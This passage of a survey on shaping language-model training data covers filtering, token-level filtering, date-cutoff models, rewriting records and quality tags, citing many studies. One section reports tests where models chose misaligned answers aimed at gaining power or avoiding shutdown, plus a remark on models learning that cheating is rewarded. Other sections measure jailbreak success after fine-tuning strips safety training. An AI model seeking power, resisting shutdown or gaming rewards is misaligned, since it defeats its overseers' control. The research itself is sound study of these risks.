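Filters also change who appears in the training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven common filters on five samples of English pages from Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. They looked up the people named in the text in Wikidata, a public database, and sorted them by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. These are the shares of mentions that five of the filters removed:

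| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Quality, by likeness to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, by likeness to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

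The word list and FastText removed sentences about women more often than sentences about men, while for Perspective the difference was tiny. The word list mostly matched sexual terms. Among Western women, the occupation that the toxicity filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not one of their most common occupations in the unfiltered text. Among post-colonial women, the occupation of model was similarly over-represented in the removed text. Quality filters removed sentences about men more often and were of little use against toxicity. The stricter one discarded 45% of the sentences but kept 69% of those that another filter had flagged as harmful.

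The choice of filter strongly affects what gets removed. Profanity-check, the classifier used for the Pile, flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged. The most frequent matches for a second word list, built from hate speech, included "slave" and "married to", so the list would remove history and biography along with abuse. The study counts only people with a Wikidata entry, who are disproportionately Western and male, so it can't show what happens to text by or about everyone else. Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones seldom describe their filters in enough detail for anyone to repeat this kind of check.

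### Filtering single tokens

Removing a whole document because of one bad paragraph wastes the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a finer method that scores each token separately. They tried to keep a model from learning medicine while preserving its knowledge of related fields such as biology. Removing medical knowledge was a safe stand-in for removing knowledge of weapons.

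They trained a small classifier to judge whether a token was medical by looking at the words on both sides of it, since "virus" may belong to virology or to computer security. They handled the flagged tokens in one of two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

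Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, which compares the compute used to train a filtered model with the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the compute if the filter removed tokens and about 1/30 if it removed documents. The effect grew with model size. For the same loss of performance on medicine, token filtering also reduced performance on biology less than document filtering did.

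The figure of 7,000 describes text prediction, so it can overstate the practical difference between the methods. On two sets of medical exam questions, models trained with either kind of filter scored close to chance. In free answers, the token-filtered models clearly lacked medical knowledge, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Randomly flipping a small share of the classifier's labels made filtering much less effective. A poor classifier could still work if the threshold was set to remove far more text than necessary and a larger model was trained on the remainder, but this also made the model worse at everything else.

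In this experiment, success means that the model doesn't know the filtered material, so the result is an imperfect guide to removing an outdated norm. People will still ask whether a tenant may object by email, and although deleting the old advice removes the wrong answer, it doesn't supply the currently correct one that the model has to give.

A model that has never trained on medical text can recognize a medical question by its unfamiliar words, but an outdated rule uses ordinary words that the model will see elsewhere. "Schriftlich", for example, is still correct in other German rules. The filtered models also struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, although they could tell medicine from everything else. A model that has never seen any old tenancy law would probably have the same trouble telling one old rule from another, which matters to anyone with a dispute from 2019.

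Token filtering could reduce the main drawback of filtering by regime. A developer could remove the one outdated sentence from a guide for tenants and keep the pages that explain what a lease is. With loss masking, the developer could even leave the old rule in as context without training the model to produce it. Rathi and Radford tested only medicine, so it is unknown whether this works for laws or norms.

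### The case for keeping bad examples

The trade-off between writing and recognizing toxic text suggests keeping the bad examples, so that the model learns what they are, and correcting the model's behavior later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, to a fixed amount of C4. They trained billion-parameter models on mixtures containing 0% to 25% 4chan text.

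They reason that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations, and that some directions overlap because the network has more concepts than dimensions. If toxic text is rare in training, its direction may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity damages those concepts too. In a toy network with four dimensions, the researchers found that the direction for a rare type of sequence overlapped less with the others as its share of the data grew.

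They corrected the larger models with a prompt asking for respectful language and with steering, which finds the direction for toxicity in a model's activations and shifts them away from it as the model writes. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' continuations of test prompts, scored by Perspective from 0 to 100.

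| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. Weak steering worked better on it than strong steering did on the clean model, and did less harm to its prediction of ordinary web text. With steering, the benefit peaked when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data and shrank as the researchers added more.

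These results call for caution. Supervised fine-tuning, the most ordinary of these methods, gained under two points. The most striking figure, 2.6, came from strong steering, which also made the model noticeably worse at predicting normal text. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can leave the steering out, so the uncorrected model is the one that matters. In a test with 200 adversarial prompts designed to extract harmful answers, attacks on the unsteered models succeeded 82% of the time when the model was trained with 4chan text and 80% when it was trained without it. With strong steering, the rates were 38.5% and 46%.

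Rathi and Radford found the opposite pattern for knowledge. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. They attribute the difference between knowledge and toxicity to vocabulary, because a model can refuse all medical questions just by recognizing what is unfamiliar, but to avoid toxicity it has to know what makes familiar words toxic.

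Outdated norms look more like toxicity in this respect, which is a reason to keep them in the training data. But the models tested on Chinese court cases recognized the old statutes and still cited the wrong version, so recognition helps only if training or the prompt makes the model use it.

### Adding examples of wanted behavior

A developer can also keep the bad examples and add good ones. One research group compared this approach with filtering, using text about AI. Language models are trained on a great deal of fiction and commentary in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and a model that has to write as an AI assistant may draw on these portrayals of its role. Storytelling conventions favor AI systems that misbehave, because well-behaved ones make it harder to write an interesting plot.

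The group pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and then midtrained them on another 50 billion. A keyword filter for text about AI flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. Other language models wrote the added examples, which were research papers, news articles and stories in which an AI faces a difficult choice and decides either well or badly. These made up about 1% of the midtraining data. Each model then had the same post-training and answered 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned action and a misaligned one that was useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The rates below are for answers without any special instruction.

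| Text about AI in training | Misaligned answers after post-training |
|---|---|
| All kept | 46% |
| All kept, bad examples added | 60% |
| Filtered out | 41–45% |
| Filtered out, good examples added | 35% |

The third figure is a range because the group reported only that the model with good examples scored 6 to 10 points lower than the filtered one, depending on the instructions. Filtering clearly reduced misaligned answers before post-training, but little of that advantage remained afterwards. Adding good examples worked better, and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered the rate of misaligned answers from the model trained with them to 24%.

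The effects of pretraining came back when the group fine-tuned the models on harmless multiple-choice and programming questions. Models pretrained on unfiltered text returned to roughly their rates before post-training, while those pretrained on filtered text kept their improvement or improved further.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of good examples from the effect of filtering, because the model trained on good examples was also trained on filtered text. The group had only preliminary results for good examples added to unfiltered text, and these looked similar. The generated documents were also close to the test, since their writers started from the scenarios in 2,671 of its questions and produced an average of 123 good documents for each. The group held out the other 1,503 questions to check for broader effects.

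The group does not recommend removing text about AI, because a model that knows nothing about AI risk would be a poor adviser on it. Another problem, raised by a critic of the experiment, is that a model that doesn't know cheating on a graded task is wrong may still discover during training that cheating is rewarded. It is then more likely to draw bad conclusions from the reward. Many of the good documents avoid this problem because the AI in them considers the bad action, explains its appeal and rejects it.

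### Models trained only on old text

Filtering by date seems simpler than filtering by content, since it requires only a date for each document. The strictest version is to train a model from scratch on no text written after a chosen year. Researchers build such models to study historical language or to test whether a model can predict events it has not read about.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They chose that date because works up to the end of 1930 are out of copyright in the United States. To catch later material, they built a classifier that looked for anachronistic phrases and removed the documents containing them.

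Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text that ends at 1913. Almost 98% of the tokens came from books in Harvard's library. The researchers removed library stamps, catalog numbers, web addresses and publishers' details, repaired words that the scanning software had split, and built a new vocabulary of tokens so that none would come from modern text.

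Date contamination, meaning material in the corpus from after the cutoff, survived filtering in both versions of talkie. An earlier, smaller version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. According to Levine and colleagues, such material usually comes from modern books with wrong dates and old books with modern introductions or footnotes.

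Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's contamination to the way library catalogs date journals. The main date can be the year a journal began, so if it was founded before 1913, volumes published decades later also passed the filter. The model learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 from these later volumes.

They also asked both models about 1,744 historical events. By a lenient standard, talkie's answers showed knowledge of 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For the more heavily post-trained version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. The low figures for later events are weak evidence that little leaked in, because a model that can recall only a fifth of the events before its cutoff will also fail to recall most of what leaked in. A larger model trained on the same corpus would probably recall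 more of it.

Filtering by date is harder when books carry no dates, as in the open collections of classical Chinese. For *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) wanted a corpus ending in 1840 and at first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. Under this rule, the surname of the writer Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, counted as a mention of the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus contained hardly any text from between 1644 and 1840 but included scattered material from the twentieth century.

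For a second attempt, Liu had a language model date 9,643 books from their titles, categories and first lines, and then deleted paragraphs with names or phrases from after 1840. Those names and phrases disappeared, but this showed only that the deletion rules had run. A search for other words from after 1840 found at least four entire books from after that year and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Any developer who filters by date could run the same check, using markers that the filter did not use.

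The effective cutoff can also come earlier than the intended one, as with the RedPajama models. Liu's model became worse at predicting court annals for events from the 1820s onwards because the official chronicles in its training data end in 1820.

### What the date filter costs

Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on recent web pages. The twin did better on standard tests on average, but about half the gap disappeared when they removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. The two models were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic.

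Scanning errors probably account for some of the rest. In a controlled experiment with old texts, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems that use AI make fewer errors, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which filtering by date is meant to keep out.

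The wording of the tests also favors modern models. Luo and colleagues took multiple-choice questions about everyday activities such as cooking and fishing and rewrote them in old-fashioned prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Unfamiliar wording therefore explains some of the apparent disadvantage of old data, but the modern model still scored much higher on the rewritten questions.

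### How post-training brings the present back

A model trained only on old text continues documents but doesn't hold conversations. The usual remedy is to train it on chats written by present-day people or models, which would put back what the date filter removed. Levine and colleagues instead made their first training examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period.

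That was not enough to make talkie follow instructions well, so the researchers used a modern model as a judge. Talkie answered thousands of prompts, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the answers, and training favored the ones it preferred. The judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round of training used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers accept that this inevitably made talkie's behavior more modern. After the process, the smaller version wrote in listicles.

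The judge could have this effect without mentioning a modern fact, because its preferences among answers come from its own period. The same thing could happen to a developer who carefully filters pretraining data for one regime and then uses a judge trained under another.

Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by allowing an answer to contain only words from a source passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected every answer that broke the rule. A version of Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and their own 1913 model later wrote questions for nearly 288,000 more answers. The resulting models followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, another historical model, whose makers had used answers that a modern model wrote freely. Modern models still helped to choose which examples to keep, so they had some influence,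 but much less than if one had judged every answer.

### How well the models represent their period

If the filter works, a model trained on old text should represent the period better than a modern model. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question names a setting, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897 or a history by an Indian nationalist in 1922, and the correct answers come from the texts.

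One version of the test compared the probability a model assigned to the authentic answer with the probabilities it assigned to wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie came first, and on fill-in questions it chose the authentic text 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin and 10.8% for a modern model more than five times its size.

In the other version, the models wrote their own answers, and the order reversed. The first two columns of scores below and the last column are out of 100. The date error is the average gap between the intended date and a trained classifier's estimate of the writing date. The last column measures how closely the style resembles human writing from the period.

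| Model | Writing in a given setting | Knowledge and inference | Date error | Human style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, post-trained | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 years | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 years | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 27.5 years | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 53.8 | 62.7 | 2.9 years | 88.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 years | 23.7 |

Part of talkie's weakness is that it is small and follows complicated instructions poorly. But there is another reason it tends to sound later when asked to write like someone in the 1840s. A date filter sets only the latest year, so talkie was trained on well over a century of pre-1931 text pooled together, probably with more from the later decades.

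GPT-6 Astra was trained on far more text about the nineteenth century, including the work of later historians, and can use a stated setting. Giving GPT-5.4 the wrong setting lowered its scores by 6 to 14 points. Still, modern models tend toward pastiche. Their characters say "thee" and "thou" where real people of the period would not, and their women are too pious. An authentic answer scores about 90 for writing in a given setting, which the models have yet to reach.

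Underwood and colleagues conclude that a historian who wants to know how likely a sentence was in 1900 needs a model whose probabilities come from the period, but that a modern model is better for someone who wants a single plausible answer. Most developers who worry about training on behavior recorded under the wrong rules want a single plausible answer, so for them these results are a reason not to use the strict date filter.

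### A few old records in a modern model

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in the table became far more convincing in style but lost some knowledge. Much narrower training can also have a broad effect. In another experiment, a modern model fine-tuned only on old names for birds began to answer questions on other subjects as though it were the 19th century. It had apparently learned both the names and the period that would explain them.

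The same thing can happen with politics. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions about economics with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The training answers were factually defensible and passed moderation. The model's answers on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste then shifted in the same direction, while its general abilities stayed intact. Graham and colleagues report that 200 questions were enough to cause the shift, and that datasets modeled on workplace advice and personal finance had similar effects.

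A filter that scores each record separately would keep all of these examples, because neither an old bird name nor a dry answer about taxes is objectionable. To catch them, a developer would have to look at what the records have in common, especially in the small datasets used for post-training, which can contain only a few hundred records.

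## Rewriting records to fit or explain their context

The developer has a language model rewrite each record according to instructions, then trains on the rewritten records. Unlike removing a record, rewriting it can in principle supply the current answer and preserve whatever else a model could learn from the record.

### Three kinds of rewriting

This invented example is written as advice for office managers from 1955: "When a typist gets engaged, congratulate her and advertise for her replacement. Give every new typist her instructions in writing, because people forget what they are told." A rewriter could do one of three things with it.

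| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Change the behavior | "When a typist gets engaged, congratulate her and ask whether she would like time off for the wedding. Give every new typist her instructions in writing, because people forget what they are told." |
| Remove only the offending part | "When a typist gets engaged, congratulate her. Give every new typist her instructions in writing, because people forget what they are told." |
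| Leave the behavior and explain it | "This advice is from 1955, when many employers expected women to stop working once they married. Replacing a typist for that reason would now be illegal in the United States." The original text follows, unchanged. |

The changed version shows the model what a manager should do now, but nobody wrote it in 1955. The shortened version contains nothing false, but the model would have to learn the current rule from some other record. With the explanation, the model can learn both rules and when each applied. The explanation should come first, because a note at the end cannot affect how the model learns the advice before it. All three versions still call every typist "her", which assumes every typist is a woman, and a rewriter looking for illegal advice could easily miss this.

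Developers already commonly remove personal data from training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sensitive personal information from all of a new model's pretraining data.

### The Safety Pretraining experiments

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared filtering, rewriting and tagging in one setup. They were concerned with harmful text rather than outdated rules, but much of their rewriting consists of explanation, which a developer could also use for old norms. They prepared the data in five steps:

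1. GPT-4o-mini rated a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). The researchers trained a small classifier on such ratings and had a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, apply the same scale. Each page received the higher of the two scores, so that few unsafe pages would slip through.
2. Llama 3.1 8B rephrased the pages that scored 1 to 3. It used one of 12 formats, chosen at random, such as a textbook chapter, a podcast or a conversation between parent and child.
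3. In the same pass, Llama added context. Its instructions were to keep the ideas, explain why each sensitive one was sensitive, and make every sentence safe even if someone read it alone. This produced more than 100 billion tokens.
4. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons. The researchers then had Llama turn these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.
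5. For the tagged version, the researchers inserted a special warning token at random points in unsafe text, at 5% of its positions. When the trained model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations, drops the half most likely to lead to the warning token, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

Early versions of the rephrasing instructions called for a summary with a disclaimer, and the results left out too much. Instructions to write a script that a teacher could read aloud to children preserved more of the facts.

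The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the different versions of the data and gave them the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterward, all the models refused nearly every such request. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which tends to undo safety training, and measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model complied with. Each row of the table from the third on adds something to the row above.

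| Training data | Attack success | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All web text, unaltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rephrased text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | not reported |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus tags and the search procedure | about 8% | not reported |

Filtering alone made the model less safe than no filtering. Maini and colleagues think that a model that never sees unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it, which fits the earlier finding that some 4chan text made toxicity easier to correct. Adding the rephrased text lowered attack success by 10 points. The benchmark averages hardly differ, but the model trained with rephrased text answered 33.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 35.2% for the model trained on unaltered text. Some facts may have been lost in the rephrasing.

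The lower rows are harder to interpret. The refusals closely resemble the behavior that the test rewards, so their benefit is unsurprising. Maini and colleagues credit the moral lessons with the largest gain, but by their own figures the lessons brought the smallest improvement of any addition. The last row combines the tags with the search procedure and all the rewritten text, so it doesn't show the effect of the tags alone. In a separate test, a model trained with the tags only in post-training had an attack success rate of about 30%. But that model had ordinary pretraining, so it also lacked the rewritten text.

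When the rewritten text is introduced also matters. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) first trained models on safe text only, then added rewritten and tagged text at different points. With ordinary sampling, the safest models straight after pretraining were those that got the added text from 20% or 60% of the way through, and the least safe were those trained only on safe text. With the search procedure, which depends on the tags, including everything from the start worked best. The models trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of trivia questions, against 12.7% for those that had the rewritten text throughout. This suggests that rewriting preserved facts that filtering lost, although the first study found no such gap.

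### Generative Data Refinement

In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) tested a lighter form of rewriting, in which a language model, usually Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, removes personal data or abuse from a record while changing as little else as possible. The researchers told the model not to add commentary, so the method changes or removes behavior but never explains it.

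One experiment measured how much useful information survives redaction and rewriting. It used 10,000 invented companies, each with a current chief executive, whose name was public, and a successor, whose name was private. Small models were fine-tuned on questions and answers about the companies. One model learned from the original data, one from data in which a commercial detector had redacted personal information, and one from rewritten data.

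| Training data | Public facts recalled | Private facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Redacted | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten | 25% | 0% |

Rewriting preserved about three quarters of the public facts that the model could learn from the original. The detector redacted people's names whether or not they were private, which left nothing useful. Such indiscriminate redaction is a weak form of removal, and a language model that deleted only the successors' names might have done as well as the rewriter. The experiment therefore mainly shows the value of reading the context before deciding what to remove. In another test, with more than 20,000 sentences, the rewriter dealt with 99% of the personal data and the detector found 53%.

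Jiang and colleagues also cleaned 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan. The average toxicity score from Perspective API, on a scale of 0 to 1, fell from 0.19 to 0.13. A model fine-tuned on the cleaned messages correctly answered 92% of questions about facts in the originals. But the rewriter wrote those questions while cleaning the messages, so the questions would also omit any fact it overlooked.

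Rewriting a dataset this way can take up to a third as much computation as training a model on it. It needs less if a smaller model can do the work, and a small Gemini model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples was better than the large one at finding personal data.

### Rephrasing the web for quality

Most large-scale rewriting aims to get more and better training text out of the web, regardless of whether the pages follow current rules. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) likens it to aggressive filtering or quality enhancement.

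*Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes REWIRE, a method in which Llama 3.3 70B identifies the purpose of a web page and writes a better version. A classifier then keeps the best tenth of the results. The researchers tested models on 22 tasks, with scores adjusted so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 1. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.317 when trained only on rewritten text, 0.362 when trained on the best original text, and 0.375 when trained on a mixture with 60% original text.

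At 7 billion parameters, an even mixture scored 0.445, while doubling the pool of original pages to choose from gave 0.425. About 82% of the rewritten documents came from pages that a quality filter would have discarded. Rewriting can therefore increase the supply of useful text, which would help a developer who has few records from the deployment regime. It can also improve the prose of an outdated guide without correcting its content, which makes the guide more likely to pass a quality filter.

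### False records and what to do with the originals

Changing the behavior in a record makes the record false. In the company experiment, the rewriter replaced private names with invented ones, so Samuel Chen, the incoming head of one firm, became Isabella Rodriguez. This protects privacy, but a model trained on the result learns that Rodriguez got the job. Similarly, a model trained on altered advice from 1955 could mislead a historian into thinking that managers of the time offered their typists time off for weddings.

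Rewriting a record to explain its context can also remove historical details. One of the original pages in *Safety Pretraining* is the caption of a postcard showing the lynching of three Black men in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920, with a note that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent answers that "some people in our country did very hurtful things". The part printed in the paper mentions racism, but not the town, the year or the sale of such postcards as souvenirs.

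The usual reply is to keep the originals. An archive lets a developer check the rewrites or redo them later, but the model still never sees the originals. Another option is to train on both the originals and rephrased copies, as in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026). That study aimed to help models learn more from a limited amount of text, so conflicting rules were not a concern.

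When records come from two regimes, training on both the original and rewritten versions brings back part of the problem. If a developer rewrites the 700 "yes" records in the earlier example to say "no" but also keeps the originals, the model trains on 700 "yes" records and 1,000 "no" records. It still gives the wrong answer 41% of the time when it samples from its probabilities. The originals need a tag or an explanation to prevent this.

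### The rewriter's own norms

A rewriter applies its own standards to everything it rewrites, much as Claude Haiku rated toxicity differently from human raters. In *Safety Pretraining*, a single 8-billion-parameter model rewrote the pages, with instructions to address middle-school children. The safety scale gives 2 points to mild legal or medical advice without a disclaimer, so a tenants' forum could be rewritten as a series of gentle talks for children that age.

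The choice of rewriter is also a concern. Maini and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which had rated an article about motorized sunglasses 4 out of 5 in an early test of possible scorers, citing self-harm and radiation. They chose a different model for the scoring. The 12 rewriting formats differ in style, but they all include the same instructions about what is sensitive. The study tested safety, general ability and unnecessary refusals, so it would not have detected whether the trained model drifted towards the rewriter's views on other subjects.

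Forbidding commentary, as Jiang and colleagues did, leaves the rewriter less room for its own opinions. For legal rules, a developer can also put the current statute in the prompt, though social norms seldom have an equivalent text. Without the statute, a rewriter trained before 2025 probably wouldn't know that German tenants may now object by email, and it might even change a page that states the new rule so that it states the old one. Statute texts greatly improved the answers of the models tested on German law, so they would probably help a rewriter too.

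### Lost variety, invented facts and planted claims

Rewritten text tends to be shorter and more uniform. In the megadocs study, web pages rephrased as encyclopedia articles averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for ordinary pages, partly because the researchers capped the length at 1,024. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues asked several small models to turn web pages into mathematics problems. Qwen 3 began 7,619 of 10,000 outputs with the same word. SmolLM2 often failed to finish its solutions, but its outputs had 1,897 different openings and made better training data.

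Mixing original text into rewritten training data helps. When Niklaus and colleagues trained models only on web pages rewritten as tutorials, the models scored 12.3 on average, compared with 13.8 for models trained on a good set of ordinary web pages. Models trained on an even mixture of tutorials and web pages scored 14.3. According to *DataOrchestra* (2026), the benefit depends on choosing good originals, since adding random ones can leave a model no better than one trained on unaltered text. Lightly rewritten text may not need added originals, since it can stay varied. The 4chan messages that Jiang and colleagues cleaned were about as varied as the originals, and much more varied than conversations that Gemini wrote from scratch.

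Rewriters also add facts of their own. One page in the REWIRE study was spam, a string of meaningless sentences containing search phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". Llama turned it into a confidently worded guide with three methods for inserting an Excel spreadsheet into OneNote. The steps may well be right, but they weren't on the original page.

Nguyen and colleagues answer that adding their rewritten text made models more truthful overall. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on a test of common misconceptions rose from 23.4% to 26.6%. But tests of general knowledge would not reveal a mistake about one section of tenancy law. A more direct remedy is to train the rewriter to stay close to its source, as *RePro* (2025) does with a reward for faithfulness. Dropping that reward made the rewritten text substantially less useful for training.

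False claims already on the page can also survive rewriting. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted claims that one brand was better than another and had GPT-4o-mini rephrase the pages in the style of Wikipedia. The claims survived in 65.3% of documents, while strings of random characters survived in 1.2%. Like these claims, an outdated rule is fluent and plausible, so rephrasing for style will often preserve it. However, nobody had asked GPT-4o-mini to check the claims. A developer who knows which rule has changed can tell the rewriter to look for it, and can then search the output for the old wording.

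### Mechanical changes and changes that need judgment

A program can rewrite a record if the old form corresponds exactly to a new one, the record clearly falls under the new rule, and nothing else in the record depends on the part being changed. When PyTorch's maintainers replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq`, a developer could update old code by swapping the names. The later replacement, `torch.linalg.lstsq`, takes its two inputs in the reverse order, which a program can handle. But it also returns its results in a different form, so later lines that use them may need changes too. The developer can at least run the rewritten code to see whether it works.

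There is no such test for legal text. In a guide to current German tenancy law, a program could replace "schriftlich" with "in Textform" wherever the guide quotes section 574b. The same replacement would be wrong in an article about a dispute from 2019. It would not be enough in a lawyer's letter from 2023 that tells a tenant their email was invalid and suggests negotiating a moving date. If the email is now valid, that suggestion no longer makes sense, and the rewriter has to work out what the lawyer would have advised instead.

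Rewriting a record to fit changed social norms usually requires even more invention. Suppose a transcript from 1960 shows a doctor hiding a cancer diagnosis from a patient. If the doctor tells the truth in the rewrite, the patient will ask about treatment and the family will have no secret to keep, so almost every later line has to change. Mirroring American driving footage had a similar problem, since it put the traffic on the left but also reversed the road signs. The transcript can stay as it is if an added explanation says that doctors in 1960 often withheld such news and that patients now expect to hear it.

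## Tagging by quality or preference

A tag can state a fact about a record, such as its source or date, or a judgment of its quality. Researchers have mostly tested quality tags on toxic text, personal data and untidy code, because a program can score these easily.

### Control codes

Tags of this sort go back to control codes, words at the start of a text that tell a language model what kind of text follows. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text labeled with such codes. An ordinary language model learns p(x), the probability of a text *x*. CTRL learns the probability of the text given its code *c*:

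p(x | c) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

The model is still trained to predict the next token, with the code as one more token in its input. When a prompt began "A knife", the code for a horror forum led to a scene with screaming and a giant spider, while the code for product reviews led to praise for a useful tool. When a rating was added to the review code, the model wrote as a delighted customer for 5.0 and as an angry one for 1.0.

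Most of these codes describe a text without rating its quality. Keskar and colleagues point out that the model does not learn whether the things it associates with a code are right or wrong. Even the rating is a judgment of the product, not the review, so a one-star review can be excellent.

### Good and bad tokens

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used tags that judge the text itself. A program scores each sentence, or each line of computer code, and compares the score with a threshold. It then inserts one of two special tokens, meaning "good" or "bad", before the sentence. Here is how this works for an invented document with two sentences, using the study's toxicity threshold of 0.00056:

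| Sentence | Toxicity score | Token before it |
|---|---|---|
| The council met on Tuesday. | 0.0004 | good |
| The mayor is a brainless crook. | 0.95 | bad |

The model trains on the whole sequence, including the two tokens, so training raises the sum

log p(good) + log p(sentence 1 | good) + log p(bad | good, sentence 1) + log p(sentence 2 | good, sentence 1, bad)

The model still learns some English from the insult, but it learns to write it after "bad". In use, the developer starts the text with "good" and sets the probability of both special tokens to zero, so the model can't write "bad" and then continue with text that fits it. As a result, only the first sentence the model writes has a token directly before it. For computer code, the researchers let the model write "good" before every line and deleted these tokens afterwards.

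The threshold was strict. Only about the safest 5% of sentences counted as good, so most of the "bad" text was harmless.

### The 2023 experiment

The models were small even for 2023, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training text. Korbak and colleagues trained them for three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal data such as email addresses, and writing code that follows Python's official style guide. They compared standard training with five methods that use the scores.

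The table shows how each method treats low-scoring text. The last two columns give the models' average results on eight tests of language understanding, after fine-tuning on each test. The Python models were not evaluated on these tests.

| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Same as other text | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | Puts "bad" before it | 71.4 | 72.5 |
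| Filtering | Removes low-scoring documents | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | Makes its tokens less probable | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight if it scores below the model's estimate | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight | 58.2 | 70.1 |

The researchers then had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. The score under conditional training was still falling when training ended. The classifier that scored these texts had also been used to choose the training tokens, so part of the improvement may come from a closer fit to how that classifier measures toxicity.

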